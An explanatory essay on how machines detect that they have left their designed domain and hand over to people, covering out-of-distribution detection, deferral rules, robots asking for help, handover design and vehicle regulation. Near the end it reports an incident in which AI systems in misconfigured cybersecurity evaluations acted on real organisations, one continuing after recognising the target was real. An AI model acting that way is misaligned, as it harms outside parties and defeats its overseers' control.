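Telling that it has left its model involves three different tasks for a machine. On a motorway, a car can check conditions that its designers listed, such as whether it is snowing. It can also look for inputs unlike its training data, such as a horse on the carriageway. It is much harder for the car to detect that an ordinary-looking scene means something different, for example that a person standing in the road is a police officer closing it.

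### Checking the listed conditions

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines monitoring the operational design domain as testing whether the conditions a vehicle's sensors measure satisfy the domain's written specification. Those measurements are largely unstandardised and can be wrong.

A driverless truck whose domain excludes heavy snow, for example, will keep driving through a blizzard if its snow detector misses it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests tracking how often the detector misses snowfall once the trucks are in service.

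An unnoticed exit can be dangerous even if the vehicle still drives normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical vehicle that can keep driving but can no longer reliably stop itself safely. If something then breaks, it will stop safely only by luck. The paper also notes that a vehicle with a humidity limit of 90 per cent could repeatedly leave and re-enter its domain when humidity hovers around that figure. Engineers often prevent this by requiring humidity to fall further, to 85 per cent for example, before the vehicle counts as back inside.

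Monitors can also use forecasts. The system in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) forecasts the measured conditions and calculates the chance that they will soon leave the domain. It issues a standard warning when that chance passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. In thickening fog, the driver might get the standard warning well before having to take over.

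*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that simulates the car's decisions in an abstract model of the road and requests a handover before trouble arises. The paper describes a study to test the idea but reports no results. The planner would still miss anything its model left out.

A machine can respond gradually to a warning. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which a vehicle approaching a limit of its domain reduces what it does before its performance becomes unsafe.

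None of this helps when all the listed conditions hold but the software still encounters something it handles badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained model only approximates its domain, so it covers some parts inadequately.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the search for inputs unlike the training data. A simple method flags an image as unfamiliar if an image classifier assigns a low probability to even its most likely label.

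Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that low confidence is not the same as unfamiliarity. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. A photograph of a cat beside a dog may produce low confidence even though nothing in it is new.

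Other detectors measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. They fail when training did not require the classifier to represent the features that set new images apart. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It represented the dogs much like cats, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

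To compare detectors, researchers often set each one so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, and then count how many unfamiliar images pass too, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains. Recent figures are poor:

- *AOE* (2026) gives results for the simple confidence method on a classifier of small photographs in ten categories. It missed 48 per cent of unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones and 32 per cent of those that didn't.
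- *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports four methods on a standard network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. On a deliberately hard set of unfamiliar images, they missed between 68 and 81 per cent.

Making a classifier more accurate doesn't reliably make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, the level reached by the standard training recipe, and then declined slightly. No detector was best for every version.

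Larger models do better, but Li and colleagues found that even their largest represented some unfamiliar images so similarly to familiar ones that no detector of this kind could separate them. They also tried adding a category for "anything else", but it worked only when the training examples resembled the unfamiliar images that turned up later, which designers can't count on for a public road.

An unfamiliar input also isn't necessarily one that the program gets wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation and two kinds of visual detail, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. They then degraded the test images in various ways:

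| Test images | Program wrong | Monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 19% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% |

The blur nearly doubled the program's errors without increasing rejections. In heavy fog the monitor rejected almost everything, although the program still located the runway correctly in 71 per cent of the images.

Dario and colleagues also combined this monitor with two others. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the design domain, and the other looked for unusual patterns in the program's internal values. On the normal images, the combination reduced the share with an uncaught error from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent. But it also rejected 31.1 per cent of all images unnecessarily, and they concluded that such performance was not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

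### What a detector can learn in principle

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from familiar examples alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no method can do this in every case, even if the two kinds of input never overlap.

Suppose a new input is a number that falls between two numbers from the training data. Familiar inputs may fill the whole range between those two, or the range may have gaps where inputs are unfamiliar. No finite set of examples can rule out such gaps.

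Learning becomes possible if designers can assume more about the data. For instance, they might know that every unfamiliar input lies more than a certain distance from every familiar one. The detector can then safely accept anything within that distance of a training example, and it covers more of the familiar range as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri found that it can also be enough to assume that the data vary smoothly.

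*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) likewise proves several impossibility theorems but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. The theorems therefore leave open whether detectors can work on real roads, but they show that a designer who relies on one is assuming something about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones.

### When a familiar input means something different

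Some changes of meaning don't alter the machine's inputs at all. The police officer on the motorway is a fairly easy case because the uniform and raised arm are visible to the camera, and designers could train the car to recognise them. The delivery firm's swing bridge is harder because the routing program gets the same distances and traffic speeds on the morning of a jam as on any other morning. No detector that uses only those inputs can pick out the bad mornings, however much data it learns from.

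Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, construct an example with a similar group of cases. A program can't separate them "even with infinite data", because only the expert has the information that distinguishes them. A changed meaning is so hard to detect because, as in this example, the deciding fact may not appear in any input.

If the bridge's operator sent the firm a signal whenever the bridge jammed, the jam would become another condition on the list, but someone would first have to think of including the bridge.

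Without that signal, the program could still learn from past deliveries how often the bridge route goes badly, but it couldn't tell which mornings would be bad, so its reason to ask the dispatcher would be equally strong every day. A dispatcher who always knew the answer would raise the average saving from 6 minutes to 9.8, so asking is worthwhile if the firm loses less from each request than it gains from saving 3.8 minutes.

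### Chow's rule for uncertain cases

Chow's rule, from 1970, makes this kind of comparison case by case. Suppose an error costs 20, asking a person costs 1, and the person is always right. If the machine's chance of error is p, acting costs 20p on average. The machine should ask when

20p > 1

or when the chance of error exceeds 5 per cent.

For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule with a single number c, the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. Here c is 0.05, so the machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 95 per cent, answers no if it is below 5 per cent, and asks in between. It doesn't need an exact probability, since 96 and 99 per cent both lead it to answer yes.

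People make mistakes too. If the person is wrong with probability q, asking costs 1 + 20q, and the machine should ask when

p > 0.05 + q

The threshold rises to 7 per cent if the person is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and to 15 per cent if the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

The rule's main weakness is that it needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, which designers rarely have. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the rule isn't appropriate when a program's confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. For example, a program might report a 3 per cent chance of error on cases where it is wrong 8 per cent of the time. It would act on all of them at an average cost of 1.6, compared with 1 for asking.

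At the police diversion, a car's program might be 99 per cent confident that the figure ahead is a pedestrian. With confidence that high, the program would not refer the decision to a person under Chow's rule. The label is correct, but it leaves out the officer's authority to direct traffic.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the person as equally useful in every case. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a program to estimate where the person is likely to be right. If every error costs the same and asking is free, the best policy is to defer when

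machine's chance of being right ≤ person's chance of being right

A machine with a 70 per cent chance of being right should keep a case if the person has only a 60 per cent chance. But it would pass the case on under the simple version of Chow's rule, because its own chance of error is 30 per cent. Designers can also add a penalty for each request to the person.

The program has one output for each possible label and one more for deferral. Its outputs are scores, s, that add up to 1. The training examples include the correct label and the person's answer. On each example, training tries to reduce

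−log s(correct label) − R × log s(defer)

where R is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, only the first term remains, so training raises the score of the correct label. When the person was right, training also raises the score for deferral. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss perfectly would produce the best deferral policy.

The test used small photographs in ten categories and a simulated person who made errors at the rates of real human annotators. The simulated person alone labelled about 95.2 per cent of the images correctly. The program labelled 52 per cent of the images itself, getting 99.2 per cent of those right, and left the rest to the simulated person. Overall accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. An older method, which estimated the machine's and the person's confidence separately, reached 95.1 per cent.

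These figures imply that the person was right on about 93 per cent of the images the program handed over, which is below the person's usual accuracy. Good deferral should produce this drop because it gives the person the harder cases.

A deferral program can learn which kinds of cases benefit from a person's extra knowledge, but only if those cases look different in its inputs. A program that receives only chest X-rays might learn to pass those with pale patches to radiologists who have the clinical history, but it couldn't learn to pass on only the patients whose notes mention a cough, because it doesn't have the notes.

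Recent research goes beyond a single, unchanging expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) covers several experts, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers advice that depends on the expert. These settings are closer to a real control room, where the people on duty change and one may be much busier than another.

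### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit how often a machine goes wrong even if its confidence scores are poor. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a large language model. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

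For a success rate of 85 per cent, the basic procedure is:

1. Collect 400 example situations and record the correct next step in each.
2. Have the language model write four possible steps for each situation, add "an option not listed here", and get the model's confidence in each option.
3. Give each situation a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
4. Sort the scores and take the 341st smallest, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.
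5. In a new situation, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

If the 341st score were 0.8, the robot would keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If its confidence were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would keep both and ask which bowl to use.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401. The correct option is in the set if that score is among the 341 smallest, and the chance of this is at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. Ren and colleagues also adjust the cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99 per cent of the example sets someone might collect.

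Poor confidence scores make the robot ask for help more often, but the guarantee still holds. In Ren and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5, a language model biased towards certain answer letters, reached the 85 per cent target but needed help 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a better model.

The guarantee also requires that the text given to the language model mention the relevant objects, that the robot be able to carry out its plan, and that the person answer faithfully. In a real kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials but completed the task in only 76 per cent. If the text left out the plastic bowl, the model might confidently choose the metal one, and the robot wouldn't ask for help.

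New situations must also come from the same distribution as the examples. A robot calibrated in office kitchens has no guarantee in a hospital ward, so the method stops being reliable when the robot leaves the setting of its examples, which is when users most need a warning. The 85 per cent is also an average. A robot that succeeded in 95 per cent of easy situations and 45 per cent of hard ones would meet the target if a fifth of its situations were hard.

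### The cost of asking too often

In another of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model had been given. Without help it succeeded in 38 per cent of trials. With KnowNo it succeeded in 74 per cent, close to the 75 per cent target, but it asked for help in 92 per cent of trials. Newer language models might need less help, but they would still have no information about preferences they hadn't been given.

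Frequent requests can still be worthwhile. The three runway monitors together rejected about 41 per cent of normal images, and the program was wrong on roughly a quarter of those. If a person always judged rejected images correctly, the monitors would be worth using whenever an error was more than about 4.2 times as bad as a request. But someone who finds that three requests in four were unnecessary may start approving them without looking, which would raise the person's error rate and make each request less useful.

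These calculations also assume that the burden of each request is fixed, but a person can handle only so many requests at once, and many can arrive together, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. If 100 programs each submitted one image a minute to the simple runway monitor, the staff would get about 19 requests a minute in clear weather, and very rarely more than 30 if the rejections were independent. In heavy fog they would get about 95.

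Designers who plan staffing from the average number of requests will miss the surge that comes when fog or a power cut affects all the machines together. A long queue also raises the penalty for asking for help. If the delay raised that penalty from 1 to 5, machines following Chow's rule would act on their own until the chance of error passed 25 per cent, at a time when errors were more likely than usual. The machines therefore need a safe way to wait, and for a car, stopping in the middle of a junction may not be safe.

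## How can the handover be designed better?

If a machine can wait safely, people have more time to respond, but they also need to understand the situation they are taking over. Designers can display more of that situation, keep people involved while the machine is working, have people and machines exchange information, or divide the work differently so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. Researchers have tested some of these remedies much more thoroughly than others.

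### Showing people the situation

Woods lists questions that people ask when automation surprises them, including "What's it doing?", "What will it do next?" and "How do I stop it from doing that?" *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two properties that would help. Observability is feedback that lets people see what the automation is doing and where it is heading. Directability is people's ability to redirect it without switching it off. The crew of the leaking aircraft could see the control wheel, but nothing showed them that the autopilot's correction was growing. A car whose automation has only an on/off switch has little directability, because a driver who wants it to take the next exit has to take over all the driving.

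Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for process plants around 1990, displays the process itself as well as the automation. Designers work out which physical relationships must hold when the process is working normally and draw them on the screen, so that people can see when one stops holding. On an aircraft, for example, the fuel missing from the tanks should equal the fuel the engines have burned. If the tanks have lost 900 pounds in ten minutes and the engines have burned 600, a display with the two figures side by side would show a gap of 300 pounds, even if its designers had never thought of a leak.

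This is a good way to compensate for a narrow model, since one physical law covers many faults that nobody listed. But people still have to think about what they see. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Deep Knowledge*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998) had people control a simulated heating plant almost daily for six months, using either an ecological display or a more conventional one. The ecological display could improve understanding and performance, but only in people who reflected on its feedback. Those who didn't could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly.

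Motorway traffic has fewer such laws, and a police officer's raised arm doesn't break any of them. Car researchers have instead tried drawing advice on the driver's view of the road. *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 25 drivers in a simulator, who each took over from the automation with four different displays. The more helpful ones laid a coloured "carpet" over the road to show where it was safe to go, or added an arrow that recommended a manoeuvre. None of the displays significantly changed how quickly drivers first reacted, but more drivers chose correctly between braking and changing lanes when they had the carpet or the arrow.

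The participants were young, averaging about 26, and faced only two kinds of situation. A more basic problem is that the machine draws the carpet from its own model. At the police diversion, it could mark a lane green while an officer was closing it, and a driver who had just looked up from an email might well believe the marking. Designers can reduce this risk by showing the evidence along with the advice. The remote assistant recognised the empty bag from the camera picture, but would have seen only the vehicle's mistake repeated if the display had shown a symbol for "large obstacle" instead.

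### Keeping people involved

If people lose track of a process because they aren't controlling it, one remedy is to give them control from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Their participants worked in a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. All groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had not taken over.

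Ten minutes of manual work is a modest burden in a control room. In a car, each period of manual driving would add two handovers, one to the driver and one back to the automation, and would interrupt whatever else the driver was doing, such as answering email.

Manufacturers of driver assistance more often keep the driver watching. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track with 106 drivers, who supervised a very reliable automated car for half an hour before it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in its path. Reminders effectively kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) saw the object and still hit it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

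The rules for driver assistance now depend on this kind of supervision. Under the UN rules, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, such systems never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for control. But in January, delegates endorsed standards that expand what the car may do under the driver's supervision, including manoeuvres it initiates itself, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group. In *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe*, ETSC objects that people can look forward while thinking about something else. The track experiment strongly supports that objection. Avenoso (2026) adds in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe hasn't improved its safety monitoring to match, so it may take some time to find out how often real drivers fail in this way.

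Giving more warning is simpler, but the machine can only warn about what it has detected. To give twenty seconds' notice at 110 km/h, the car must detect an obstruction 611 metres ahead. Its cameras probably can't identify a police officer at that distance, so it would need a traffic report. Longer notice works best for planned events, such as the end of a motorway. If the event is unexpected, the car can gain time by slowing down as soon as it issues the alert, although slowing in fast traffic has risks.

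A more ambitious approach is for the person and the machine to drive together. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, compare this to riding a horse. Rider and horse can trade control or share it, and the reins let them negotiate speed and direction without either one letting go. Shared control is appealing because a driver could feel the machine hesitate, as a rider feels a horse hesitate, and learn that something is wrong before any alarm sounds. But it also requires the person to stay involved in the driving, and many people buy automation so that they can do something else.

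### Passing on what each side knows

Hospital doctors hand over whole wards of patients at the end of a shift, and they have a tested method for it. I-PASS is a checklist for what the outgoing doctor tells the incoming one:

- how ill the patient is;
- a summary of the case;
- a list of things to do;
- what might happen next and what to do if it does;
- a repetition of the main points by the doctor taking over.

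*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals before and after they adopted I-PASS, over 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Harm that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, which suggests that the hospitals hadn't simply begun to treat healthier children. Handover conversations took about two and a half minutes per patient, almost the same as before.

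This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, although errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The study had no separate comparison group, and the hospitals introduced training, observation and a publicity campaign along with the checklist, so the checklist may account for only part of the improvement.

Gary Klein, who had studied the fire commanders, worked with Woods and others on what a machine would need in order to cooperate in a similar way. Their *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004) starts from what they call a basic compact, in which people who work together agree, usually without saying so, to keep their understanding of the situation aligned and to tell the others if they can no longer take part. The United Airlines captains who pretended to become incapacitated broke this compact, and so does automation that fails silently.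 The ten challenges include making machines that are predictable, accept direction, make their status and intentions obvious, interpret their partners' status and intentions, and help to manage attention. The last challenge is to limit the effort that coordination takes. The article sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment.

A driving system could use part of the I-PASS checklist. Before the police diversion, it might announce: "Stopped traffic in 400 metres. Person in the road, reason unknown. If you don't take over, the car will stop in this lane." The driver would learn from "reason unknown" that the system can't explain why the person is there, and could then confirm the plan by choosing to follow the officer. But the message takes several seconds to hear, and the system may fail to detect that its information is incomplete.

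People other than the one at the controls also need shared information. In *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, Boy (2020) explains that TCAS moved authority over collision avoidance from controllers on the ground to a machine on board. Boy's project on sharing authority in aviation examined the Überlingen collision in detail and stressed the need for a common frame of reference. If the controller's screen had also shown the TCAS instructions to the crews, he might not have repeated his instruction to descend.

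People also have to pass information back to the machine. When the swing bridge breaks on Monday, the dispatcher could enter "bridge closed until Friday" instead of just changing that day's route. The routing program would then avoid the bridge for the rest of the week, whoever was on duty. If the bridge reopened early, the entry might cause a few needless detours, but these would cost the firm much less than one trip to a closed bridge.

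This works only if the program can represent the fact. A routing program without a variable for closed roads cannot use the dispatcher's report that a road is closed, whereas a doctor can take in an unexpected remark, such as that a child's mother is frightened of needles. A language interface could accept a much wider range of remarks, but the routing program would still have to use them correctly.

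### Removing the urgent handover

The remaining strategy is to dissolve the problem, in Ackoff's term, by rearranging the work so that safety never depends on a person taking over at short notice. For cars, Frizell and Weir recommend going straight from Level 2 to Level 4, with a formal handover when the vehicle nears the edge of its domain. They make an exception for short tasks such as parking, where the driver can stay engaged. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between Levels 2 and 3, where the automation is good enough for drivers to stop paying attention but not good enough to do without them. The industry hasn't avoided Level 3, though. Mercedes' Drive Pilot won approval as a Level 3 system in December 2021.

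It also helps to ask people for decisions that allow them more time. Boy reproduces a pilot's description of aviation automation as four nested loops. The innermost corrects speed or heading about every half second, guidance works over about 15 seconds, navigation over a minute, and air traffic management over ten minutes. A person choosing a different route therefore has about a minute to think, while someone who suddenly has to hold the aircraft level has almost no time. Designers can leave the fast loops to the machine and ask people for facts, permissions or changes of plan, which is the kind of help a remote assistant gives in J3016.

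The largest body of evidence comes from driverless taxis, which have nobody on board to take over. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92 per cent lower. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the comparison depends on how well they estimated the human rates. It also measures the whole service, including its sensors, choice of streets and remote staff, so nobody can say how much of the benefit comes from having no fallback driver. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that a car needs a person ready to take the wheel.

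This approach is less flexible, because a company has to restrict the service to places where the vehicle can always stay safe without a driver, and it requires remote staff. When Waymo's cars all requested help during the power cut, the requests queued in an office, so the urgent handover had in effect moved there from the driver's seat. A safe stop also relies on the same model as the rest of the driving, and Cruise's taxi was carrying one out when it dragged the woman along the road.

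Frizell and Weir would avoid Level 4 as well as Level 3 on warships. They point out that a system that works alone only briefly saves little labour, while one that works alone most of the time leaves its operators out of practice. A ship hit by a missile can't stop and wait for them to catch up. Frizell and Weir also warn that designers can create a Level 3 arrangement by accident. If two jobs in a control room are automated and one person watches both, that person becomes a monitor, even if each system looks independent in the design.

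### What the rules require now

A person can reasonably carry a duty to take over only with enough time, the necessary information, and the authority to act. The main rules differ in which of these they protect:

| Rule | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | A warning and a picture of hands on a steering wheel | The driver can take control |
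| New UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer must show that the arrangement is safe | Enough to take over, shown continuously | A fallback user takes control on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No minimum | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | The overseer can disregard, override or stop it |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Long enough to prepare and take control | A demand that the user can perceive | The user takes control, with legal protection until the notice ends |

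UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature. Its "transition demand" is what J3016 calls a request to intervene. The demand has to escalate within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin to stop in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 110 km/h, it would travel 306 metres in those ten seconds and another 117 while braking at that limit. For a planned event, the car has to issue the demand early enough to complete this stop before the event, so the driver's failure to respond shouldn't cause a crash. After a severe fault, it can begin stopping immediately.

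Ten seconds may be enough for most drivers to regain control, but the regulation does little to help them understand why they need to. The required picture of hands on a wheel shows them what to do without explaining the situation. The car also checks that the driver is available, which requires at least two signs, such as blinking or touching the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. A driver absorbed in an email could easily meet that test.

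The newer UN rules cover a wider range of automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN vehicle standards forum approved them in June. There are two nearly identical texts because two groups of countries belong to different agreements. Neither text automatically becomes law in every country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries such as the United States have to bring the global version into their own rules. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft of the other version, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

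Manufacturers will have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* says the rules rely more on this case, safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests. This suits open roads, where no list of tests could cover every situation, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the quality of the manufacturer's argument.

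The rules separate features that need a fallback user from those that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security products, says that a system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the vehicle to a safer state if nobody responds. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which creates no new obligations, includes a proposal to define the areas where a ready user might have looked, including the windscreen, windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, a look at just one could be enough. In Endsley's terms, this checks whether the user was in a position to perceive the road, but provides little evidence of comprehension.

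Another proposal requires the system to continuously give the user enough information to take over. Its examples are ambient lighting, dashboard symbols and changes of colour. These could show drivers whether the car is driving itself, which prevents one serious kind of confusion, but a coloured light can't show that the road ahead is closed.

Draft British guidance would have the system detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as a police officer's order to pull over or avoid a road. A feature with a fallback user could hand control to that person. Otherwise, the manufacturer could use remote staff or let the officer drive. This gives somebody the authority to obey the officer, provided the system recognises the instruction.

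The manufacturer's tests will largely determine whether the user has enough time. The draft guidance recommends testing people who are representative of real users, not just engineers, and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants. If all 50 people in a test take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 people without a failure. A separate proposal on testing the fallback response no longer mentions user numbers or statistical methods, so an assessor may have to press for them.

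Engineers also have no settled way to analyse these hazards. They have traditionally relied on the driver to keep a car under control when something fails. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that automation undermines this assumption and develops a method for tracing hazards when control is shared. She tried the method on several driving features, including automated lane keeping, but engineers working on real products still need to test it.

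British law deals more directly with blame. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge" from prosecution for how the car drives while an approved feature is in control. If the car signals that the user must take over, the protection lasts through a transition period, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. Throughout that period, the car must keep driving safely, and it must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The motoring federation FIA takes a similar position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, arguing that responsibility shouldn't pass to users while the system is driving and that regulators shouldn't underestimate what they demand of people who supervise it.

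The Act's test of "long enough" is better than a fixed number if regulators apply it to slow and disabled users as well as average ones. But the test covers the time needed to take control, and a user may have control for several seconds before understanding the road. The full scheme isn't running yet, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have it running in the second half of 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but cars fall mainly under vehicle law. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were to apply from August 2026,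 but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028.

Of the four sets of rules, Article 14 is the most explicit about information and authority, but it sets no minimum time. If an employer asks a recruiter to check 400 automated rejections in an eight-hour day, the recruiter has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to notice a missing qualification, but hardly enough to telephone an applicant about a career gap. A regulator could decide that such oversight isn't effective, but the employer would have to guess in advance how much time is enough.

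All of these rules cover people taking over in much more detail than giving control back. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft UN requirement for immediate feedback when a user tries to activate a feature. This feedback tells the user whether the car has accepted control, but it doesn't give the car anything the user has learned. The UN group has also left remote assistance, and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance, for later work. GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and final proposals a year later.

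## Do AI systems with broad knowledge still miss the context?

A language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text, can use remarks its designers never planned for, such as a dispatcher's report that a swing bridge is closed until Friday.

A language model has general knowledge of bridges, contracts and programming languages, but it can't take into account that a particular bridge has closed unless it is given that information. Knowledge of a particular situation also includes unwritten standards, decisions a team made last year, and who has authorised what. A language model may have more information about refund law than anyone in an office and still lack the information that refunds over £200 there need the manager's approval.

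### What an AI agent has to go on

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Software assembles a text containing the user's instructions and what the agent has read and done so far. The language model uses this text to produce an action, such as opening a file. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and repeats the cycle until the job is finished. Apart from what it learned in training, the language model's only source of information is this text. The text has a maximum length, so on a long job the software may have to shorten or drop older material.

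Suppose the delivery firm asks an agent to plan tomorrow's rounds and keep costs down. The agent can open the customer list and a map, book vans, send emails, and keep notes from earlier days in a memory file. This morning a clinic rang to say it would be shut tomorrow, and the clerk who took the call told only the driver. The agent has no way to find this out. Access to the phone log would help only if the clerk had written the message down.

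The information and tools the agent does have can mislead it. If its memory file says "bridge closed" without a date, it may send vans the long way round for months after the bridge reopens. A tool that can book extra vans doesn't show whether anyone has agreed to pay for them.

An AI agent given false instructions can miss the context, just as the radar at Thule did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's AI systems acted on three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The systems mostly took these organisations for parts of the simulation described in their instructions. Accurate instructions would probably have prevented most of this, but one system continued after recognising that its target was real.

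### A trial with experienced programmers

Software projects are a good place to study local knowledge because programmers write so much down and still leave a lot out. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

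The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor whose agent can search and edit a project's files, with language models from early 2025.

The programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent. At that rate, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, but the programmer would believe it had taken 80.

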